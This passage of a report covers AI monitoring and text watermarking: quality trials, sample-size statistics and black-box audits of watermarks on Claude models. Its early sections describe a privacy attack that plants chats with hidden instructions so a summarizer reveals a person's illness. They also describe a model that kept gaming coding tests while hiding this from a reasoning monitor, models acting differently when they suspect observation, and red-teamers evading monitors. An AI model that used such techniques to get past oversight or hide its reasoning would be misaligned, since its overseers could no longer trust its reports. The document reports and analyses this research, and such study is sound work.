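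The protections in ordinary analyses can fail as well. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and plants chats designed to join the same group as that person's conversation. If a group must contain 50 chats to be kept, the attacker plants 49, so the group appears only if the target's conversation joins it. Instructions hidden in the planted chats then make the summarizing model reveal the person's illness. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and its answers were almost always correct.

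In August 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude use through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. An outside audit for the pilot didn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit left out attackers who plant conversations, and that outside access gives people more reason to attempt this attack. An attacker on the live service would have to get enough planted chats into the same sample as the target, possibly by sending millions of them, so the 65% figure doesn't measure the risk to a typical user. It does show that removing names and grouping conversations doesn't guarantee privacy.

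### Training on the verdicts

A monitor's verdict can change a model's answers months later if developers use it in training. Penalizing flagged answers or removing flagged conversations from the training data gives the next version different weights. The monitor may still be read-only while each version is in use, but the output distribution changes from one version to the next.

Training on verdicts can also make the monitor less accurate. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often stated this plan in its reasoning, where another model could easily spot it. When the researchers penalized reasoning that revealed such plans, the model stated them less often, but with enough training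 it kept cheating without mentioning it, so alarms fell much further than cheating did.

A developer who sees fewer alarms after such training can't tell from the alarms alone whether behavior has improved. One safeguard is to keep a separate monitor whose verdicts never influence training. Anthropic has added a classifier to some of its riskier training environments and says it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Keeping training and monitoring apart seems difficult in practice. Anthropic's training exposed written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report.

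Even without an automatic penalty, a monitor's verdicts can influence training through the people who read them. Anthropic expects investigations of incidents to change how it trains later models. That may well be desirable, but a provider that does this can't claim that monitoring left the next model unchanged.

### Models that suspect observation

A model can behave differently if its prompt suggests it is being watched. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of tasks that look like ordinary work and 0.1% of tasks that look like tests. Switching on a silent monitor changes neither rate, because the prompts stay the same. Adding "this session is monitored" to every prompt might lower the 1% rate, but it would also change the output distribution.

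The guarantee therefore holds even if a model suspects it is being tested, but test results may not apply to ordinary use. In this example, a developer who measured misbehavior only on test-like tasks would underestimate it tenfold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Monitoring real use helps if the monitor can recognize the harm, because it covers the prompts that matter.

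Information about a monitor can also reach a model through its training data. Anthropic's public report on Mythos Preview omits details of known weaknesses in its monitoring, partly to keep them out of future training data. The report acknowledges that an AI with enough understanding of its situation could in principle predict some of these weaknesses. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name the omitted ones.

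### METR's judgment of Anthropic's monitoring

METR has examined Anthropic's monitoring more than once. For the Mythos Preview report, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past the internal monitors and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The best attack strategy almost always escaped detection, though the monitors caught most other attacks.

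In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses that section of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because of the limits of the models' capabilities rather than monitoring, other safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

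Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. In METR's judgment, an outsider who read only the public report would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring. Studying Claude's answers couldn't have corrected that view, because a read-only monitor leaves them unchanged.

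## Measuring whether quality changed

If a monitor only reads, an experiment that compares answers with the monitor on and off should find no difference. The same experiment is more informative for a watermark, because the proofs for distortion-free watermarks cover the sampling rule averaged over keys, and usually only one answer at a time. Customers receive many answers, generated with one fixed key by a particular piece of software. A bug, a repeated context or a changed temperature could therefore lower quality without contradicting the proofs.

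### Designing the comparison

A provider who can switch the watermark off can run a randomized trial. Both arms need the same weights, system instructions, sampling settings and filters. The software assigns each request to an arm at random before generating an answer, and the graders don't know which arm an answer came from.

The unit of assignment limits what the trial can detect. If the software randomly decides whether to mark each answer, a user who presses "retry" gets a mixture of marked and unmarked text, which hides any loss of variety. Assigning each user or task to a single condition avoids this, but the independent observations are then users or tasks, which are fewer than answers.

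The tester should choose the measures before seeing any results. With 20 independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, a harmless change has a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) defines five statistics, including perplexity, and compares marked and unmarked answers to the same prompts in 12 combinations of language and subject. It records the size of each shift but not its direction. These sizes are above zero even between two unmarked runs, so they need a chance baseline like the one Wu, Chen and colleagues used in their repeated-prompt test.

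A quality test also needs to sample many keys. Suppose every question in a multiple-choice test ends in the same few tokens, so that Gumbel-max with one key gives the letters A to D the same random numbers in every question. Suppose also that the model always gives the correct letter a probability of 60% and splits the rest equally among the other three. If each letter is correct equally often, the score under that key can only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The average over keys is still 60%, but a tester who used one key could measure a large gain or loss no matter how many questions the test had.

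An evaluator needs many random keys to test the proof, and the deployed key to measure what customers receive. If a provider tries several keys and deploys the one with the best score, the key is no longer chosen at random, so the proof no longer applies.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that quality stayed the same. With 300 answers per arm and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 8 percentage points either way. Even if both arms scored the same, the watermark might be lowering the success rate by 8 points.

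An equivalence test requires the provider to show that quality is preserved. The tester first states a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and accepts that quality is preserved only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. This rule has at most a 5% chance of passing a watermark whose true effect is as large as the margin. If the margin is chosen after the results are in, passing the test proves very little, because someone can always choose a margin wide enough to pass.

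### How many answers a test needs

To detect a change in success rate from p₁ to p₂, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is the probability that the trial detects a real change of this size. For a drop from 50% to 49%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 answers per arm.

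| Change to detect | Answers per arm |
|---|---|
| Success falls from 50% to 45% | 1,600 |
| Success falls from 50% to 48% | 9,800 |
| Success falls from 50% to 49% | 39,000 |
| Success falls from 50% to 49.9% | 3.9 million |
| A serious failure rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. An equivalence test with a margin of one point needs slightly more answers, about 43,000 per arm, for an 80% chance of passing a watermark that has no effect.

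Using the same prompts in both arms can reduce these numbers considerably. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% of the time on the rest. The overall success rate is 50%, and most of the variation comes from the difficulty of the prompts, which is the same in both arms. Comparing the arms prompt by prompt removes that variation and lowers the requirement from 39,000 prompts to about 14,000, each answered once per arm.

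Repeating prompts is less helpful. Under Gumbel-max with a fixed key, 100 answers to one prompt are identical, so they provide only as much information as one. A tester who counted them as 100 observations would get a confidence interval ten times too narrow for that prompt.

For agents, the tester should score whole tasks. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each with a 7 in 10,000 chance of a fatal mistake, so the agent completes about half of its tasks. If a fault in the watermark raised that chance to 8 in 10,000, the completion rate would fall to about 45%. Detecting the change would take about 1.2 million individually scored steps per arm or about 1,700 complete tasks per arm, though running that many tasks of this length still takes a lot of computing.

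### The live trial in Gemini

Google ran the largest published test of how a text watermark affects quality. It served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, according to a passage from Dathathri and colleagues' *Nature* paper quoted in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. Neither difference was statistically significant. Google then put the non-distortionary version into production.

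Both differences are tiny and favor the watermark. But Google calculated the rates as shares of the votes, so their precision depends on the number of votes, not on the 20 million responses. If users voted on 1% of responses, split equally between the two arms, each arm would have 100,000 votes, and the 95% interval for the difference would extend at most 0.44 percentage points either way. If they voted on only 0.1%, it could extend 1.4 points. Either interval would rule out a large loss of quality in ordinary use, but one extending 1.4 points would not rule out a one-point loss.

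Votes are also a crude measure. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, objects that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot names bananas instead of pineapple as a favorite fruit. The objection is fair, and the provider can test it by adding a third arm with a known, slight fault, such as a slightly weaker model or a mild red-green watermark. If that arm gets measurably worse votes, finding no difference for the real watermark is stronger evidence that quality didn't change.

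Dathathri and colleagues also had human raters compare marked and unmarked answers side by side, and according to Anthropic, the raters saw no difference in quality. Side-by-side comparison is better than votes for judging wording, because the rater sees both versions and has to choose. Meta's raters made 6,000 such comparisons for TextSeal, in five languages, and also saw no difference. If each of those comparisons had produced a preference, the share preferring marked text would be known to within about 1.3 percentage points.

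None of these tests covers everything a customer might call quality. In a vote or a paired comparison, users judge the responses they see, so the results can't show whether five responses to one prompt are too similar. An average over chats also provides little evidence about agents that work for hours, or about failures so rare that they hardly change the complaint rate.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral report

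Anthropic says its internal testing found no impact on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. Its announcement gives no sample size, measures or margin, so readers can't tell whether the tests could have detected a one-point loss or only a ten-point loss. "Creativity" might include variety between answers, or it might mean a grader's score for single stories. Anthropic also relies on Google's trial, but those results apply to Claude only as far as the two implementations match, and Anthropic describes its own as "a version of" SynthID-Text.

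OpenAI tested the textGrain watermark on its model Astra. According to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, Astra showed no practically meaningful loss on several standard benchmarks with the watermark on. "Practically meaningful" is the right kind of standard because it allows for losses too small to matter, but the article gives neither the margin nor the scores. A benchmark average can also stay the same when a gain in one area, such as general knowledge, offsets a loss in another, such as coding.

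The French company Mistral announced its own watermark on December 2, 2026. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a Gumbel-max scheme that uses several sets of secret keys and can also mix in fresh noise. Mistral reports that the watermark preserves quality, keeps nearly the same variety as unmarked text, and is detected 91 to 95% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Mistral also has machine-checked proofs, which make mathematical errors much less likely. The proofs can't show that a live service uses the settings the theorem assumes, so a randomized comparison is still worth running.

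For single answers, the independent evidence broadly agrees with the providers. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a review of text watermarking under the EU's AI Act, finds only a modest rise in perplexity for distorting schemes and, as the proofs predict, no difference in perplexity or human evaluations for distortion-free schemes.

### What tests of single answers miss

Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, argues that "no quality impact" is too broad a claim because the human tests covered only single responses. He quotes the SynthID-Text paper's supplement, which says its guarantee "does not necessarily preserve diversity across multiple responses." The supplement adds that this loss of variety could lower the quality of a system that generates many responses and selects the best.

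The loss can be large. Suppose a model solves a problem 50% of the time, and the software draws five answers and keeps a correct one if there is one. If the answers are independent, at least one is correct 97% of the time. Under Gumbel-max with a fixed key and no other source of variety, all five answers are the same, so the success rate stays at 50%. A test that scores one answer per prompt would find no difference between these systems. SynthID-Text leaves some variety under each key, so its loss would be smaller.

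Copies also make agreement between answers less informative. Keyvan points out that some users repeat a question and trust the answer if it keeps coming back. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, five independent draws will all give it about once in 400 attempts, while five copies of one draw will all give it 30% of the time.

Keyvan cites an experiment by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who reproduced SynthID-Text on an open model and asked it five times to describe a trip to a coastal town. Four of the five marked answers began almost identically, while the unmarked model produced three different openings. Five answers to one prompt are too few to measure the size of the effect, but its direction matches the supplement's prediction. A proper test would generate several answers to each of many prompts and compare how much they overlap. Sander and colleagues measure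 this overlap with Self-BLEU, which scores how much wording an answer shares with the other answers to the same prompt.

### Studies that found losses

Several academic studies have measured a clear loss of quality, most of them with watermarks that change the average probabilities. *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2024) tested three schemes that favor a pseudorandom subset of tokens at each step, as red and green lists do. Performance fell by about 7% on multiple-choice questions, 10 to 15% on short answers and 5 to 15% on longer text such as translations. These results are good evidence against the schemes tested, but such schemes had never been proven to preserve quality.

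Multiple-choice questions show how such a loss arises. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and one wrong answer 40%, and the watermark adds δ = 2.5 to the score of green tokens. If only the right answer is green, its probability rises to 95%. If only the wrong answer is green, the right answer's probability falls to 11%. Half the time both answers have the same color, and the probability stays at 60%. On average, the right answer's probability falls to about 56%, whereas a distortion-free rule would keep it at 60%.

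In *MARKMYWORDS*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) compared both kinds of watermark on the same tasks. They tested more than 1,200 combinations of scheme and settings, and used an 8-billion-parameter language model to grade 296 book reports, stories and news articles for each. With suitable settings, even red and green lists lowered the grade by at most 1%. Piet and colleagues conclude that ordinary prose doesn't need a distortion-free watermark. But a model that small may miss differences in wording that a careful reader would notice.

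On multiple-choice tests, the schemes differed as the theory predicts. Red and green lists caused 5 to 10% more mistakes with Llama 2 and 2 to 7% more with Mistral's model, while models using other schemes could answer the questions without losing accuracy. The results for code were more surprising. The table shows them for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 1, with the settings that worked best for prose.

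| Watermark | Coding tests passed | Programs detected as marked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | Not applicable |
| Red and green lists | 11% | 40% |
| Gumbel-max | 11.5% | 58% |

Gumbel-max preserves each token's probability on average, but it lost almost as much as the distorting scheme. It derived its random numbers from the previous three tokens and marked 95% of tokens. Sander and colleagues note that such short contexts often repeat in code and long reasoning, which breaks the guarantee for a whole program.

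A further result from Piet and colleagues supports this explanation. The versions that passed as many coding tests as the unmarked model drew their random numbers from a list of at least about 16 entries, independently of the preceding tokens. Their watermark was harder to detect, and the most efficient version left a detectable watermark in only 28% of programs. The size of the Gumbel-max loss is less certain. If each of the 300 coding problems counted once as a pass or a failure, the 6-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 points.

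A provider can restore the whole-answer guarantee in at least two ways. It can use repeated-context masking, or it can continue the earlier Gumbel-max race from the distances that remain, a method Sander and colleagues credit to Gloaguen and colleagues. A tester evaluating a watermark for code should check that one of these methods is on. The tester should also look for tournament matches with three or more candidates, and for rules that skip tokens without correcting for their probability, because either one breaks even the single-token guarantee.

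Distorting schemes can also do better on code if they are applied to fewer tokens. *Watermarks Without Verification* describes a study in which a distorting watermark on every token made programs fail more tests, and restricting it to high-entropy tokens reversed most of that increase. This makes sense because one unlikely symbol can stop a program from running.

Quality can also change in ways that a coding score would miss. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) measured truthfulness, safety and helpfulness in four models trained to be helpful and harmless. They tested red and green lists and a form of Gumbel-max. Some watermarked models became more helpful but less safe, while others became more cautious and less helpful. Generating two to four watermarked answers and choosing the best with a separate scoring model restored or exceeded the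 original scores.

Their results don't contradict the proofs for distortion-free watermarks, because they modified Gumbel-max to get more varied answers, and the modified version is not strictly distortion-free. The results still matter to developers, who often make small changes like this. A provider that alters a proven scheme should measure refusals and harmful answers again, as well as the quality of the prose.

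### Does steering word choice adulterate writing?

In August 2026, Gruber argued in Daring Fireball that Anthropic's watermark corrupts everything Claude writes. He pointed out that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and said he wants a model to choose "the very best, most precise words at every single decision point." Because a watermark sometimes makes the best word less likely and a worse one more likely, he concluded that it must make the text worse, and that the only question is how much. 404 Media criticized Anthropic on similar grounds and reported that many people were angry.

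Goedecke, in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, replies that the unmarked model didn't always choose the best word either. If Claude gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%, readers get "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark, because the watermark changes only the source of the random choice. Tim Bray, who sums up the method as "Remember the seed," reached much the same view in *Text Watermarking* (2026).

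The mathematics supports Goedecke on single answers. Gruber describes the watermark as using red and green lists, which lower quality in some of the tests above, but SynthID-Text works differently. Its distortion-free version leaves the average of any score unchanged, even one based on Gruber's sense of how well each word fits. The key makes the better word less likely in some places and more likely in others, and the two effects cancel exactly.

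Gruber also suspects that readers didn't notice the change in Gemini because its prose was already mediocre. A trial on one model can't rule out that readers might notice the change in a better one. But the cancellation doesn't depend on how well the model writes, so for single answers the proof is stronger evidence than the votes.

However, "only the source of randomness changes" is accurate only on average over keys. Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's textGrain paper, told 樊 that once the key is fixed, the odds in a given context have changed. A writer who asks for the same sentence ten times may well notice this, but a reader of varied text can't, because the next context gets a different shift.

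If the software uses a distortion-free rule and handles repeated contexts, the evidence therefore goes against Gruber's claim that the watermark must make each text worse. It also goes against Anthropic's unqualified statement that watermarking "does not impact the quality of Claude's output," if quality includes having several different drafts to choose from. In a follow-up that Keyvan quotes, Gruber acknowledged that the watermark might be harmless but called this highly unlikely.

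Gruber's objection is only partly about quality. He finds it offensive that anything other than the user's needs should influence the words a tool writes, and he would presumably still object if the watermark passed every test. An equivalence trial can show that his text is no worse, but it can't settle whether he should accept a mark that he didn't ask for and can't switch off.

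## Checking the claim from outside

Customers who doubt a provider's claim can usually see only prompts and answers, not the token probabilities, the key or the sampling code, and they can't switch the watermark off for a randomized trial. They can collect many answers and test whether the provider's promised distribution could plausibly have produced them. This works best for models with public weights, because an auditor can compare the answers with those from a trusted copy. For a closed model such as Claude, an auditor can only compare some of its answers with others.

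### Comparing an API with a reference model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the comparison as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could come from one distribution. Their preferred test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then computes

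average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the API answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

The expected value is zero if the two distributions are the same. In the soup example, the reference gives "hot", "salty" and "thin" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the API has quietly removed "thin", leaving probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and 0. Two reference answers match 38% of the time, two API answers match 53% of the time, and one of each match 42.5% of the time, so the result is about 0.06. To see how large a value chance alone could produce, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and repeats the calculation.

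Real answers are much longer than one word. For 25 prompts and answers of 50 tokens, Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁷ combinations of prompt and answer. Most are gibberish, but the number of plausible answers determines how many samples a fully general test needs. Suppose the reference chooses evenly among k answers and the API uses only a random half of them. The total variation distance is 0.5, but the reference could also give every answer the API gives. The auditor can tell them apart only because the API's answers repeat more often, and repeats become common only after about √k samples. With 50 bits of entropy, k is 2⁵⁰ and √k is about 34 million. Every two additional bits double the number of samples needed. If the auditor doesn't know the reference probabilities and has to sample both models, the number needed in the worst case grows faster, in proportion to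 k^(2/3), a standard result in distribution testing.

Practical tests need far fewer answers because they look only for certain kinds of difference. Counting matching positions reveals whether a token has become more or less common at a given position, but it misses changes in which tokens occur together. Suppose the reference answers "yes yes" or "no no", each half the time, and the API gives all four combinations of "yes" and "no" equally often. Each position is "yes" half the time in both cases, so the test's expected result is zero however many answers the auditor collects.

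This simplified test still detects common changes well. With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false positive rate, its median detection rate was 77.4% across compressed models and models with a red-green watermark. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either level of precision as genuine and flagged 11 endpoints, for less than $1 per audit. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from Meta's published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed; the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. A flag shows that the distributions differ, but not whether the provider compressed the model, changed a setting or made a mistake.

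*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses only one API answer per prompt. The auditor draws many answers, typically 100, from the trusted copy and ranks the API's answer among them by how unusual its tokens are. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The prompts can be ordinary questions, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognize the audit and send those requests to the genuine model.

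When a service watermarks its output, the test result can depend on whether the tester collects one answer per prompt or several. Under Gumbel-max with a fixed key, ten answers to the same prompt would be identical, so a test that repeats prompts would flag the service even though the watermark is distortion-free. If the tester collects one answer to each of many different prompts, nearly every context gets fresh random numbers, and the answers should look like the reference. Both results would be correct, because the first test examines the joint distribution under one key and the second approximates the average over keys.

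### Why no test can prove a difference of zero

Suppose the API's distribution is at distance d from the reference. The distance between two collections of n independent answers is at most n × d, and no test can flag the changed API more often than the unchanged one by more than that. Therefore

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + n × d

With 250 answers, a distance of 0.0001 and a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible test detects the change at most 3.5% of the time. Collecting more answers raises this limit, but with any finite number, a small enough difference would still go undetected. The provider's claim also covers every possible prompt, and the auditor can try only some of them.

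An auditor can bound the difference in any feature chosen in advance. If a particular error never appears in 3,000 independent answers, its rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If half of 10,000 answers from each source mention a price, the two true rates differ by at most about 1.4 percentage points, at the same confidence level. Bounding the total variation distance is much harder, because the bound has to hold for every feature at once. In general, that takes almost as many samples as there are possible answers.

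### Rounding, batching and sampler settings

Even an honest provider doesn't reproduce the reference distribution exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times.

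Lower precision makes these differences larger. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125. If rounding raises the logit of one of two equally likely tokens by a whole step, that token's probability rises from 50% to 53%. Typical differences are much smaller, but they can still change the text. If rounding has a 0.1% chance of changing each token, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of changing somewhere, and everything after that point may differ. Comparing two answers word for word is therefore a poor test, even when both runs use the same random numbers.

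Sampler settings cause larger shifts. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists temperature, truncation, default system prompts and repetition penalties among the choices that honest providers make, often without documenting them. An auditor who treats only one configuration as genuine will accuse honest providers, but raising the alarm threshold to allow for many configurations makes real changes harder to detect. Once calibrated for this variety, adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues never detected a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model.

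*API-TAIL* proposes a test that first allows for shifts that affect every answer. It measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, finds the temperature at which that measure is normal on average, and counts the answers that remain extreme. On 26 honest endpoints, its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and each audit cost under $0.16. However, it never caught one older release of Qwen at that rate when the release was served from its developer's own platform with default settings.

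An endpoint that passes this test looks like the claimed model under some reasonable configuration. Its output distribution may still have changed, because the test is designed to ignore differences such as a new temperature. To isolate the effect of a watermark, an auditor needs two versions of the service that match in every other setting.

### Verification with the provider's help

*DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests of distributions from checks that use the same sampling seed as the provider. With the seed, a verifier can rerun a request on a trusted copy and expect the same token at every step, apart from occasional differences due to rounding. A single long answer provides hundreds of comparisons. A watermarked service, however, derives some or all of its random numbers from a secret key, so the provider would have to share the key with the verifier, and anyone who has the key can forge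 the watermark.

Another approach is hardware attestation, in which a secure chip certifies which software is running. Cryptographic proofs can also establish that a provider ran a particular computation, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to identify a model using only very short answers. Models asked for a random number or a coin flip have characteristic biases. There are few possible answers, so the auditor can estimate their frequencies with relatively few queries. The test gives good evidence about which model is running, but little about whether its longer answers have changed.

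### Testing for a watermark without the key

A presence test looks for signs of a watermark in a model without comparing the model with an unmarked copy. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* introduced three such tests, each based on a different way secret values repeat.

The first test checks whether a word's probability depends on the few tokens just before it. The tester prompts the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. Ten openings and nine digits make 90 combinations, each repeated about 100 times. In an unmarked model, one fruit may be more likely after "I bought" and another after "I ate", but changing the digits should have little effect. A watermark that hashes the last four tokens makes the same fruit more likely after "3333" whatever the opening, and perhaps a different one after "7777".

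The second test requests 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long, and counts how many are distinct. An unmarked model should rarely repeat itself at that length. If a watermark starts each continuation at a random place in a list of 256 secret values, the model would produce only about 251 distinct continuations. With 2,048 values, it would produce about 791.

The third test exploits repeated-context masking that carries over from one answer to the next. The auditor makes the model repeat an unusual string before choosing between two fruits. The watermark applies only to the first request with that context, so later requests show the model's original probabilities. After the provider clears its record of contexts, the auditor asks again and compares how often the model chooses each fruit. About 150 requests are enough.

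On open models, the tests detected red and green lists, the list-based schemes of Kuditipudi and colleagues, and reweighting schemes including DiPmark. The estimated cost was under $3 per audit. The first test also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B. The tests found no watermark on GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, none of which had an announced text watermark on its API. Switching the watermark off for every second request didn't hide it reliably. A variant inspired by the undetectable scheme of Christ and colleagues was harder to find, but its mark was also weaker.

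### An audit of Claude

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, applied the first test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had announced carries a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic hadn't published the settings, and Desyatirikov had no access to the detector. The unmarked controls were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic's support page then listed without a text watermark.

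The first ten configurations, run in September 2026, found nothing on Fable. They used runs of 6 to 24 digits, number words, nonsense words and different lists of fruit, and some made the model write a paragraph first. One was uninformative because Fable chose "pears" in 612 of 628 answers.

An experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-3B suggested a possible reason. Desyatirikov measured how consistently a digit shifted the choice across the ten openings, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was 9 with the standard SynthID-Text software and 1 without a watermark. Desyatirikov then changed the software to treat contexts in the prompt as already used, and the score fell to 1. Because the model copies its digits from the prompt, the change switched the watermark off where the test measured it. The rest of the text would still have carried the watermark. This shows how the test can miss a watermark,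 but not that Claude's software works this way.

Two attempts to repair the test failed. One described the number in words ("twelve copies of the digit 3") to keep the number itself out of the prompt, but naming a digit made even an unmarked Qwen model prefer certain fruits. The other asked for two lines and compared the fruit chosen after a repeated number with the fruit chosen after a new one. It worked on Qwen but gave a false positive on the unmarked Haiku, because the request to repeat a number influenced the model's first choice of fruit.

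In the final design, the model had to copy a 40-digit number without the spaces between its digits, so the unbroken run of digits first appeared in the answer. Nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit, and the model chose among plums, limes, dates and kiwis. Desyatirikov fixed the main statistic and the conditions for a positive verdict before collecting the data.

Desyatirikov measured the effect by removing each opening's preference, averaging the share of the model's favorite fruit for each final digit, and subtracting the lowest average from the highest. The difference was 0.57 for Fable, 0.07 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for Sonnet 5. Fable chose kiwis 72% of the time when the number ended in 2 and 19% when it ended in 5.

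Under the planned analysis, the result was still inconclusive. Fable's safety filter refused 44% of these requests about fruit and classified them as cybersecurity. The number of first-round refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the final digit, which violated a condition of the plan. If the filter had removed some fruits more often after certain digits, it could have created the pattern. The main statistic's p-value was at most 0.0005, but this limit rose to 0.055 with another published method of estimating the noise.

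By November, Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as watermarked too. Desyatirikov sent them the same prompts again and also tested two newer models that had carried the watermark since release. The filter refused none of these requests.

| Model | September 2026 | November 2026 | Correlation with Fable's pattern, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.57, marked | Not repeated | Not applicable |
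| Sonnet 5 | 0.12, unmarked | 0.47, marked | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.07, unmarked | 0.13, marked | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Not tested | 0.48, marked | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Not tested | 0.39, marked | 0.89 |

Sonnet 5's shift roughly quadrupled. Like Fable, Sonnet 5 now chose kiwis more often than usual when the number ended in 1, 2, 7, 8 or 9, and less often when it ended in 3, 4, 5 or 6. The drop was largest after a 5, at 30 percentage points for Fable and 27 for Sonnet 5.

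Models that share watermark keys and divide the number into the same tokens should show matching patterns. Sonnet 5.5 met the planned rule, but Sonnet 5's result was again inconclusive because its p-value limit of 0.016 was above the required 0.01.

### Could something else explain the shift?

The size of the shift on a single model is weak evidence of a watermark. Fable might just prefer certain fruits after certain digits, and an unmarked Qwen3-8B showed a shift of 0.59 on the same 40-digit test, slightly more than Fable's. A fixed preference is harder to reconcile with Sonnet 5, which acquired the pattern between September and November under the same model name. When Desyatirikov changed the first 39 digits of Fable's number, the pattern across final digits also changed, as it would if the watermark depended on a hash of the preceding tokens.

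The safety filter is also an unlikely explanation, because Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 showed the pattern without any refusals. Anthropic might have changed something else about Sonnet 5 between the two tests, and its support page doesn't rule this out. But an unrelated change would have to produce nearly the same pattern Fable already had.

It is unclear why Haiku 4.5 met the plan's definition of no shift even after Anthropic listed it as watermarked. Anthropic warns that changing the sampling settings can make this model's watermark unreliable, but Desyatirikov used the defaults. Haiku copied the number correctly in only 46% of answers, which would weaken a pattern that depends on exact digits, though probably not erase it. Haiku's watermark may also be weaker. On Qwen2.5-3B, the original test detected SynthID-Text with a single tournament layer in only 13% of trials, even with 1,000 answers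 per combination.

Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift. The strongest evidence is the before-and-after change on Sonnet 5, and observing it depended on good timing. Now that Anthropic has marked both controls, a new auditor could not repeat that comparison. An auditor looking for an unannounced watermark would also not know when to collect the "before" answers.

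### Why the shift is compatible with a distortion-free watermark

A shift of 0.57 is consistent with the claim that the watermark is distortion-free, because the claim is about the average over random keys, while the audit holds the keys fixed and changes the context. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose "kiwis" or "limes". With a single tournament layer, the probability of kiwis becomes 0.75 in a quarter of contexts, 0.25 in another quarter and 0.5 in the rest, which averages to exactly 0.5. But nine contexts under one key have an 85% chance of including both a 0.75 and a 0.25, which gives a shift of 0.5.

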